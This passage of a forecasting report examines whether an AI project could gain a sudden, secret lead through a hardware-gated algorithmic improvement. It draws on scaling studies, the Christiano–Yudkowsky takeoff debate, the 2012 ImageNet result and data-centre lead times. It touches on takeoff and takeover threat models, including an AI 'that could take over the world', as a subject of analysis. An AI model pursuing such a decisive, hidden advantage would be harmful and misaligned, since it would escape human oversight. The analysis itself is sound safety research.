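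At around 10²⁰ FLOP, the published figures for the gain from mixture-of-experts differ by more than a factor of ten, perhaps because the designs differ or because some of the dense models were less well tuned. In the studies that give figures at two scales, the gain grows with compute, but slowly. In the more optimistic one, it doubles as compute rises 100,000-fold. Over the same range, the fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers imply that the gain from switching to Transformers rises nearly 90-fold. If mixture-of-experts is counted as a scale-dependent change, the share of the reconstructed total that comes from such changes rises from 88% to about 97%, but mixture-of-experts looks like a poor candidate for a sudden lead.

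Reinforcement learning may matter more, since Forethought believes that using it to train models on problems with checkable answers has probably produced the largest single leap of the last few years. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that, on some benchmarks, training the first models to reason at length was worth roughly ten times more compute in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. This estimate measures the gain at one point in time, but nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with scale. Small models trained this way do seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI also points to an experiment in which changes to the reinforcement learning method altered the slope of the training curve.

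It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning depends on scale as the Transformer does, and a cleaner test would be difficult to design. Reinforcement learning is the last of several training stages, and its effect depends on all the earlier ones. Its main value may also be in helping models solve problems unlike those they trained on, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure this.

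### How far to trust the total

The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs in the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the typical notable model of 2023. All the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. A straight line fits the results very well across the two or three orders of magnitude tested, but the trend may well bend over the next five.

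Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their estimate of the total gain is to the gap between the two slopes. If the gap is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, and the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If they change the slope without holding the curves in place, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. This second range is less informative because many of the curves no longer fit the measurements even at small scale. In both cases the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so the evidence for their share is better than the evidence for the total.

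The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can scale, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The team did search for good learning rates at each size, and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse. But they left out later LSTM variants, and they acknowledge that a wider search might find settings with better scaling. Similarly, researchers long believed that the traditional rule for adjusting parameters was much worse for Transformers than its replacement, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better settings made the LSTM's curve steeper, the Transformer's gain at large scale would shrink.

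The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because it counts arithmetic but not training time. An LSTM has to process a text in order, while a Transformer can spread the same text over many processors at once, so a very large LSTM would have been slower to train than the FLOP count suggests.

The 22,000 that needed explaining is also uncertain, so it is little reassurance that 3,360 is within a factor of seven of it. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for a bias in the historical data could reduce the 22,000 by about a factor of ten, to around 2,200. In that case, the reconstruction's 3,360 would exceed the progress it was meant to explain.

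### The case for better data

Epoch AI's 2026 review offers better training data as a rival explanation for fast progress. Its author's best guess is that software now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than the software behind OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The two models' designs don't differ enough to account for a gain that large, but better data could explain much of the rest. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and process the text heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate some with other models.

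Some of the gain from this last source comes only from how compute is counted. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of its training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Still, the review treats both data and scale dependence as important. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

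Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied.

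This conflicts with Gundlach's findings less than it seems to. The oldest recipe Patel and Han tested is GPT-2's, which already uses a Transformer, so their experiment doesn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs. They also searched for the best split between model size and amount of training text for each recipe, which excludes the gain from the Chinchilla correction. They were therefore mainly comparing data with a collection of improvements that Gundlach's ablations had also found to be small. The two teams also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured a model's error in predicting a fixed type of text, which is hard to compare if the text changes. Patel and Han measured how often models answered questions correctly, which depends heavily on whether the training text resembles the questions.

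The gains from better data may instead shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A project moving to much larger machines might therefore lose some of the advantage that filtering gave it on small ones.

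Scale explains a large part of past AI progress, but models of a fixed and modest ability have also improved considerably without more compute. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that a program called nanochat now matches it for $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly divides this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. This breakdown is a guess by somebody who says he is no expert, but it attributes a 100-fold improvement to software and data. Little of that could have come from the Chinchilla correction, which is worth little at this scale, and none from the switch from LSTMs, which had already happened.

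### What premise 1 has earned

The evidence supports one part of the first premise, that the gain can be large. Even the lower of the more reliable estimates, 485-fold, comes mostly from two changes whose benefit depended on scale. There is less evidence for the other part, that some improvements help only on more hardware. The Transformer was useful on small machines from the beginning. The Chinchilla correction is a better example, but by 2023 its gain was less than 4-fold at typical scale.

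Both gains also grew slowly. Leaving out mixture-of-experts, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute to roughly 1,700-fold at 2023 levels, an increase of about two-thirds each year. Over those six years, the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, or nearly 5,000-fold in total. To get the same increase in advantage within weeks, a project would have needed all of that additional computing power at once. It would also have needed exclusive use of the design, but Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, so every competitor with enough machines could use it.

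## Whether one project could have the improvement to itself

Google published the Transformer design. A project that kept such a design secret would still risk rivals discovering it independently. But if the improvement needed future hardware, rivals would at first have good reason to look elsewhere.

### Why rivals might miss it

A hardware-gated method looks like a failure on small machines. With the curves used earlier, even a laboratory with ten times the crossover compute would see an error only 4% lower, which it could easily put down to luck or better tuning. Forethought points out that measuring a scale-dependent improvement takes tests at many scales, while one test is enough for a scale-independent improvement. Few developers can afford the largest tests, and they would have to pay for them after the method had lost every cheaper one.

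Larger developers also gain more from such a method once everybody has it. Suppose one firm trains with 1,000 times the crossover compute and another with 10 times. The method multiplies the first firm's effective compute by 16 and the second's by 2.5. The first firm has only 100 times as much actual compute as the second, but matching it with the old algorithm would take about 630 times as much compute as matching the second. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude from their measurements that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. This widens a developer's lead over rivals with less compute, but gives it no lead over a rival with an equal machine and the same method.

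Small developers sometimes compete through better ideas. A reader commenting on *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of a 2021 discussion, gave the example of DeepL, a small translation company. The reader found DeepL's translations noticeably better than Google's, although Google had orders of magnitude more compute, data and researchers. But the published comparisons the reader then looked up disagreed about which was better, and another reader doubted that Google had much incentive to improve its translator.

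Secrecy has also become more common since Google published the Transformer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. An AI project today may learn that a competitor's model is better without learning why.

Rivals can get an improvement even if its developer says nothing about it. Employees take what they know to new jobs, and California, where several of the largest laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Rivals can also study a product's answers or have the same idea themselves. By the mid-1970s, mathematicians in British intelligence had worked out the main methods of public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key. Britain kept the discovery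 secret until 1997, but American academics found and published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, so Britain had them to itself for only a few years.

### How long a gain could stay hidden

Growing compute makes rediscovery easier. Forethought compares a new algorithm with a "well-tuned baseline", an old method that people have spent years adjusting. The first version of a new algorithm is usually badly tuned, so the comparison can hide a real advantage. As compute grows, the advantage of a scale-dependent method eventually outweighs the bad tuning, and researchers need less judgement to recognise it. This is why Forethought thinks researchers in 2026 would notice even a badly built Transformer.

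The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a good version of the new algorithm has a gain of (C/C₀)^0.4 and a rival's clumsy version has a tenth of that gain, the clumsy version matches the old method when (C/C₀)^0.4 = 10. This happens at about 320 times the crossover compute. The table converts such multiples into years, assuming that rivals' compute starts at the crossover point and grows 4.1-fold a year, the past rate for notable models.

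| Share of the gain that a clumsy version delivers | Compute at which it matches the old method, as a multiple of C₀ | Years after the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| One third | 16 | 1.9 |
| One tenth | 320 | 4.1 |
| One hundredth | 100,000 | 8.2 |

These delays are long compared with a few weeks, but the same calculation limits how much the project can gain before its rivals notice the method. If rivals have equal machines and their attempts deliver a tenth of the gain, they will notice the method once the full gain passes ten. For a gain of 100 to stay hidden, their attempts would have to lose 99% of it. The leader can gain more unnoticed if its rivals have smaller machines. If their compute is a tenth of the leader's, the leader's gain can reach about 25 before their inefficient version breaks even.

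The limit applies only if rivals try the idea. A method that nobody else has thought of could stay hidden at any size, and so could one that fails completely until somebody adds a missing part. The number of people able to try an idea also matters. Forethought expects researchers to explore the algorithms that suit a given scale more thoroughly as more of them get access to that much compute. The first project to reach a new scale is therefore alone in exploring those algorithms only until the next few projects reach it.

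A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on sudden AI takeoff, expects an entirely new approach to AI to work first on a massive amount of compute, and to take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability. On this view, someone with a much bigger cluster would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. That would make a small, unknown team less likely to be first, but the owner of the bigger cluster could still be the only one with the new approach.

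### Christiano and Yudkowsky

A long argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky centres on whether somebody could find an improvement far ahead of everyone else. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Christiano as the heir to Hanson's gradualism. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth somebody's while six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform it, because the earlier developer would have had six months of absurd profits.

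In written exchanges with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano said he expected there to be little for one group to find alone. He argued that valuable technologies generally take a lot of work, and that the prospect of a large return draws more people into doing it. By the time AI is close to transforming the economy, he expected the field to have spent trillions of dollars on research and the leading projects to have already taken the easy gains.

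Yudkowsky replied that progress in the parts of a technology does not translate smoothly into effects. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20, let alone 95% of the effect on the world. He knew of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. The Wright brothers had built earlier aircraft, but none that flew 80% slower. On this view, a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, and people can usually identify their predecessors only afterwards.

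Christiano answered that the Wright brothers' plane needed a lot of improvement before it was worth much, which was also why so few people were competing with them. He accepted nuclear weapons as a much better example of a sudden advance. But the country that built them accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and he thought even they were a much smaller jump than the one Yudkowsky expected from AI.

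Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to settling a question with numbers when they discussed the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980, which put the first version of AlphaGo roughly on trend. He first estimated that its successor was about six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky objected that stones might have been chosen in hindsight to make progress look smooth, and when Christiano recalculated with rating points, he got a larger jump. The successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five. After allowing for more hardware and for flaws in the ratings, he settled on roughly ten years ahead.

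One laboratory did jump a decade ahead in a narrow field. Christiano's explanation was that hardly anybody had invested in Go before, and that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly sided with him, had used the same reasoning to bet on AlphaGo before its best-known match, which is some evidence that the explanation wasn't invented afterwards. The explanation suggests that such jumps become harder as spending grows, and AI as a whole now has far more money behind it than computer Go ever did.

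Yudkowsky's most relevant example was an AI system that works only after a missing technique is added, such as batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a manageable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but denied that it happens to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already tried the obvious fixes. If he is right, leading developers should rarely encounter the exception to the limit on hidden gains, which is a method that fails completely without one missing part.

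Researchers disagree about how much the history of other technologies can tell us about AI. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued that the power of a new kind of bomb depends on physics, and that the history of boats and buildings is almost no help in predicting it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the history more useful. If one technology in 20 has brought a sudden jump, he would start with a chance of about 5% that the next one will, then look for specific reasons to raise or lower it. For nuclear weapons, that reason was entirely new physics. He saw no equivalent for AI because he wasn't persuaded that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do. Shah's approach seems more reasonable, but the 5% was an illustration, not a measured rate.

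Christiano's argument predicts that a slightly worse version of the improvement will come first, but it doesn't guarantee that a rival will build that version. It might be the same project's smaller training run from the month before. His point about profits partly addresses this, since a developer with something almost as good would normally want to sell it, and everyone else would learn from the sale that it was possible.

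### Technology X

A reader of the debate objected that whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group invented some Technology X and suddenly produced transformative AI with it, a follower of Christiano could say that AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't, so the jump fits the theory. The theory would then explain any outcome. The reader accepted that the theory might still be right if more of the same were enough to reach transformative AI, but asked why anyone should be so confident that it is enough.

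Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels, rockets, semiconductors or any other technological goal. If unnoticed approaches often overtook the leading one, people should be able to find many examples, but he thought such cases made up a small share of progress. He added that when a new approach does win, it usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody pays attention until it pulls ahead, but in a large one people usually start investing heavily well before it catches up, so there is plenty of warning.

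He was less certain than the reader had supposed. He gave about a 30% chance to a takeoff in which the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four years, and perhaps a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines.

The reader answered that a technology can be ahead in the laboratory long before it is ahead in the market, and that dangerous AI might not need to reach the market. Software also needs less work than most technologies to get from an idea to a working version. Another participant thought the size of the world mattered more. A successful startup can be worth billions of dollars within a few years, but none had reached a trillion in less than a decade, and a project that outweighs everybody else would have to be even larger.

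Christiano's picture of two crossing curves fits a hardware-gated improvement very well, and diffusion language models may be a current example. But he allowed, as an exception, that something new can seem to appear suddenly when a big private project keeps its work secret for a while, for instance until it has put in 20 person-years. In 2021 he thought this was becoming rarer. The largest laboratories have grown more secretive since then, which suggests the opposite, at least for their methods.

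### What would change Shulman's mind

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky asked what evidence would show that his view was right. Shulman named huge kinks in the error curves for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, if they came from "a local discovery that is much bigger in impact" than something like the Transformer rather than from larger inputs. He thought past data on software showed steady progress without such jumps. A discovery of that size would be unlikely, and it would be even less likely to arrive just as AI began to speed up its own development.

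Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he didn't think a sharp drop in error would need anything much bigger than the Transformer. He declined to predict a kink within three years, and expected kinks to become more likely as transformative AI came closer. A kink would therefore be much stronger evidence for his view than the absence of one would be against it.

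Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether the Transformer would count as the kind of innovation he had in mind. If so, she wasn't sure they disagreed, because trends fitted to past software progress already include discoveries of that size. Their disagreement would be about much larger innovations.

Nothing public seems to have met Shulman's test so far. Training models to reason through reinforcement learning is the nearest candidate, because it improved both mathematics and programming. But its estimated gain was about tenfold on some benchmarks, while the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. The two figures measure different things, but the smaller gain counts against the method having passed the test. The method didn't stay exclusive for long either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024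 without publishing the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper explaining how it was trained.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest is probably the best-known case of an old method that suddenly succeeded on new hardware. Contestants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and his colleagues Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, of the University of Toronto, reached 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%.

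At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, a gain of 10.5 points would have taken more than four years, though two contests are too few to establish a trend. Part of the margin came from combining several networks, some of which had also trained on extra photographs. A single network without the extra photographs had an error rate of about 18%, still low enough to have won easily.

Very little of the method was secret. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it, and so which way to adjust each one. By 1989 Yann LeCun was using it at Bell Labs to train convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, to read handwritten digits. The Toronto network was a much larger convolutional network, with about 60 million parameters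 and some newer training techniques.

The hardware was no secret either, since the team used two graphics cards of a kind sold for computer games. Other researchers had already trained convolutional networks on graphics processors. In 2011 a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber used this approach to win a contest for recognising traffic signs, and scored better than people did. So at least one rival had had both the method and the hardware for a year or more.

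The advantage Hinton's team had was mostly conviction, along with the skill to make a large network train well. Many computer vision specialists thought neural networks had already been tried and had failed, and poor results on earlier hardware gave them reason to think so. A project could have the same kind of advantage with a hardware-gated improvement today, since its rivals might know the method but have stopped paying attention to it.

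The advantage lasted about a year. At the 2013 contest, the startup Clarifai won with an error rate of 11.7%, and several other teams beat the 2012 result. Most leading entries were now convolutional networks. Krizhevsky had published his code. The three researchers had sold their new company to Google for a reported $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid.

It is hard to say how long they could have stayed ahead by keeping quiet, though a few weeks would have been easy. Without the contest result, other vision researchers would have had less reason to change their minds. But the Swiss group was close behind and speech researchers were already using large neural networks, so a lead of several years seems unlikely.

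### Current leads

The largest developers now lead one another by less than a year, at least in the models they release. On Epoch AI's (2026) capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimate that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are about four months behind.

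Such figures make it unlikely that any developer has had a large and lasting advantage in its public products. They suggest that rivals can usually produce something as good within months, by copying the method, finding another one or using more compute. The index doesn't show which of these happened. It could also miss a secret method that cut a developer's training costs tenfold, because the developer might use it to make a cheaper model with an ordinary score.

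The figures also don't cover models that developers keep for internal use. A release makes catching up easier, because rivals then know that the result is possible and can test the product for hints. They have neither advantage when a model is hidden, so the time they take to match a released model may be a poor guide to how long a hidden one would stay unmatched.

A developer that holds a model back forgoes revenue that would help pay for its next machine, and an improvement that depends on future hardware needs an expensive one. Still, developers routinely hold models back for a few months while they test and adjust them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It had the model largely to itself for about seven months, much longer than the sudden-lead argument requires, and gained a better product but no power over its rivals.

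## How fast the hardware and the training could follow

OpenAI had GPT-4 largely to itself for seven months, starting when training ended. A project whose improvement needs future hardware must first get the machines, find some evidence that the method works at larger scale, and complete a full training run. Testing and post-training, which are shorter stages, then turn the trained model into a useful one. The weeks in question start when the hardware arrives, so they don't include construction time. But construction time does affect how much warning rivals get and whether they receive similar machines at about the same time.

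### Getting the machines

The wait for compute depends mostly on how much of it a project wants. When the largest AI supercomputer was still Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Epoch AI estimated these lead times:

| What the project needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| To rent up to a few thousand chips | under $30 million | hours or days |
| To buy tens of thousands of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
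| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year to the wait, though Epoch AI says it could add as little as four months. Some builders are also much faster than others. For example, xAI finished Colossus, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

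The largest AI data centers now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), such sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing the racks of chips and connecting the network.

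Many projects also run late. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* reports that the analysts Sightline Climate expect 30 to 50% of the American data centres due in 2026 to be late or cancelled. At least 16 gigawatts was due by the end of that year, but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction, and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. The main shortages are of grid power and electrical equipment such as transformers. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the previous year's projects were also late.

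Components are also scarce. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* quotes an analyst who says costs have risen about fivefold for memory and threefold for storage since early 2025. The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

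These delays make a temporary lead more likely. Two rivals may order similar data centres for the same month but receive them half a year apart, longer than a training run, because one had to wait for electrical transformers.

### Checking, training and testing

Training a new leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Faster machines have not shortened them, because developers use the extra computing power for larger runs.

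The project will want to test the method at intermediate scales before it commits a whole data centre for three months. If the full run takes 90 days, a test with 1% of its compute takes about a day on the same machines, and a test with 10% takes nine days. So the tests might add two weeks if everything works the first time.

For a hardware-gated method, though, the small tests are the least informative. Suppose the new machines allow a run with ten times the crossover compute, and the error curves are those used earlier. The 1% test then uses a tenth of the crossover compute, and the new method's error is 5% higher than the old one's. The 10% test uses exactly the crossover compute, so the methods tie. Even in a test with 30% of the compute, which takes four weeks, the new method's error is only about 2% lower. The project can look at how the gap changes from one test to the next, but it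 will have to begin the full run without having seen much of an advantage.

The project could do some of this testing before the hardware arrives. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. A large developer therefore has plenty of compute for experiments, but in this example the old machines reach only the crossover point, so tests on them can't show a gain.

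Post-training can take from days to months. A developer that plans to use the model only internally can skip much of the testing that a public release would need, though at some risk to itself. Two weeks of tests, three months of training and a few weeks of post-training add up to about four months between the arrival of the hardware and a finished system.

A project could put its improvement to use within weeks if it applied to post-training or to how a finished model uses compute while answering, because the project could start from a model it already had. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is one such method, but it is unclear whether its benefit depends on scale.

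### Steady growth

Hardware could arrive by steady growth, in a new cluster, or through the redirection of chips that already have other work. The least dramatic of these is steady growth. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. (The figure of 4.1 used earlier covers notable models of all kinds.)

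At a growth rate of fivefold a year, compute rises by about 13% in four weeks. If a project starts at the crossover point and its gain is (C/C₀)^0.4, the gain reaches a factor of about 1.05 after four weeks and 1.9 after a year. These numbers are illustrative, as are the error curves behind them, but a 5% gain in a month is too small to worry a competitor.

The largest American developers would also pass the crossover point at roughly the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned the equivalent of several million, of which DeepMind probably used slightly under half. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate xAI was eight or nine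 months behind it.

Chinese developers are further behind, at least in the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a newer xAI site that is now the largest in the world. At fourfold growth a year, the Huawei site is nearly two years behind. An American project could therefore have the necessary hardware well before any Chinese rival, but probably not before its American rivals.

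Growth in compute may soon slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it, and they can't do this indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their growth depends on how fast factories can make chips. Longer lead times would also slow growth, although Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers can give training a larger share of their compute. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the gain would be 1.03 four weeks past the crossover and 1.4 after a year.

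### A new cluster

A single large data centre could give its owner a more sudden increase. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the record rose in small steps, the largest of which was a doubling in February 2025, when xAI expanded Colossus from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents. A developer that doubles its compute from the crossover point gets a gain of about 1.3.

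The record also passed from one site to another seven times between August 2024 and May 2026. Colossus held it longest, for nearly ten months, which is enough for two or three training runs. Colossus 2 may keep it longer, since Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. However, Epoch AI also projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, and that three competing sites would reach about a million each between October and mid-November. If those dates hold, rivals will get comparable machines three to five months later, which is about as long as the first user needs to produce a finished model. xAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, which rents part of it.

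Nobody seems close to a tenfold jump over all rivals. Such a jump would take about 11 million H100 equivalents at a single site, and the world had roughly 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so ten gigawatts would cost around $440 billion. Investors are unlikely to pay that much at once for an uncertain return. Epoch AI expects them to prefer steps of at most tenfold, checking the results after each one. In early 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

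The thousandfold jump considered earlier, which gave a gain of 16, would need new chip factories, which take years to build. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen point out that if a developer had to expand chip production greatly, the world would see how powerful its AI was, and suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would gain a say in what happened next. But they think a developer might not need new factories. When they wrote, AI chips took up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and the rest went to products such as phones. Converting all of it to AI chips would increase their supply nearly sevenfold, but this would take more than a few weeks, and the chips would not all go to one customer.

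A company that designs its own chips has a better chance of getting hardware that others can't. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. That one quarter's shipments exceeded all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, but it could presumably keep more of them.

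### Chips that already have other work

The quickest way to get a lot of compute is to take over chips that are already in use. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus data centre from SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal covered over 220,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts, available "within the month". Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June, which would mean that it took over one of the world's larger data centres in under four weeks. The deal also took that compute away from xAI, a competitor.

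For Anthropic this was still a modest increase, since the site has about 276,000 H100 equivalents, at most 28% of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. Anthropic promised the new capacity to paying subscribers in its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. A developer that moved chips from customers to a secret training run would lose revenue, and its customers would notice the slower service.

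Renting all the available hardware would not give a leading developer a tenfold increase in computing power either. For that, OpenAI would have needed 17 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than the world had in operation.

The developer could find more compute for training by stopping its own research, including the experiments that lead to its next model. If final training runs get between 10 and 23% of the research budget, putting all of that budget into one run could raise training compute to between four and ten times its usual level. This is an upper limit because the chips are spread over many sites. The largest site that OpenAI used in late 2025 had the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s, and OpenAI shared that capacity with Microsoft. Epoch AI notes that training one model across several campuses is uncommon and that nobody has demonstrated it at the largest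 scale.

The increase can also happen only once. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) notes that the share of chips used for training can't rise above 100%, and that further growth then requires more factories.

Rivals could redirect their own chips just as quickly, but a rival that doesn't know about the new method has no reason to shut down its research or turn customers away. A project could therefore most easily get a real head start by redirecting its chips, though the limits on this are fairly tight.

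### Converting the gains into months

A sudden gain can be measured by how long the field would normally take to make the same progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute, the amount the old algorithm would need for the same result, grows 15-fold a year. A jump in effective compute by a factor of J then equals 12 × ln J / ln 15 months of ordinary progress.

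If a project at the crossover point suddenly gets ten times the compute, the new method multiplies that gain by 2.5, so effective compute rises 25-fold. That equals about 14 months of ordinary progress. A rival that gets the same hardware but keeps the old algorithm also gains 10 of those months, so the method itself adds only about four.

If somebody instead discovers the algorithm when compute is already 1,000 times past the crossover point, the method alone gives an immediate 16-fold gain, equal to 12 months of progress. But if compute grows fivefold a year, the idea would have to go unnoticed for more than four years after the crossover. For the reasons given earlier, that is likely only if nobody else has seriously tried it.

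The results depend heavily on the gain exponent, which is 0.4 in the example. They are illustrations of how the arithmetic works, not forecasts.

| Gain exponent | Gain after four weeks of growth | Gain after a year of growth | Effective compute after a tenfold jump | Gain if discovered 1,000-fold past the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.025 | 1.4 | 16 (12 months) | 4 (6 months) |
| 0.4 | 1.05 | 1.9 | 25 (14 months) | 16 (12 months) |
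| 1 | 1.13 | 5 | 100 (20 months) | 1,000 (31 months) |

An exponent of 1 corresponds to the deliberately extreme model described earlier. Even in that model, four weeks of steady growth add only 13%. A late discovery would equal two and a half years of progress.

The rate of ordinary progress is also uncertain, mainly because the threefold figure for software is. Greenblatt and Mallen estimate three- to fourfold a year, while the best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 review was about tenfold. If software progress is tenfold, the field advances 50-fold a year. The tenfold jump is then worth 10 months instead of 14, and the late discovery 8 to 9 months instead of 12.

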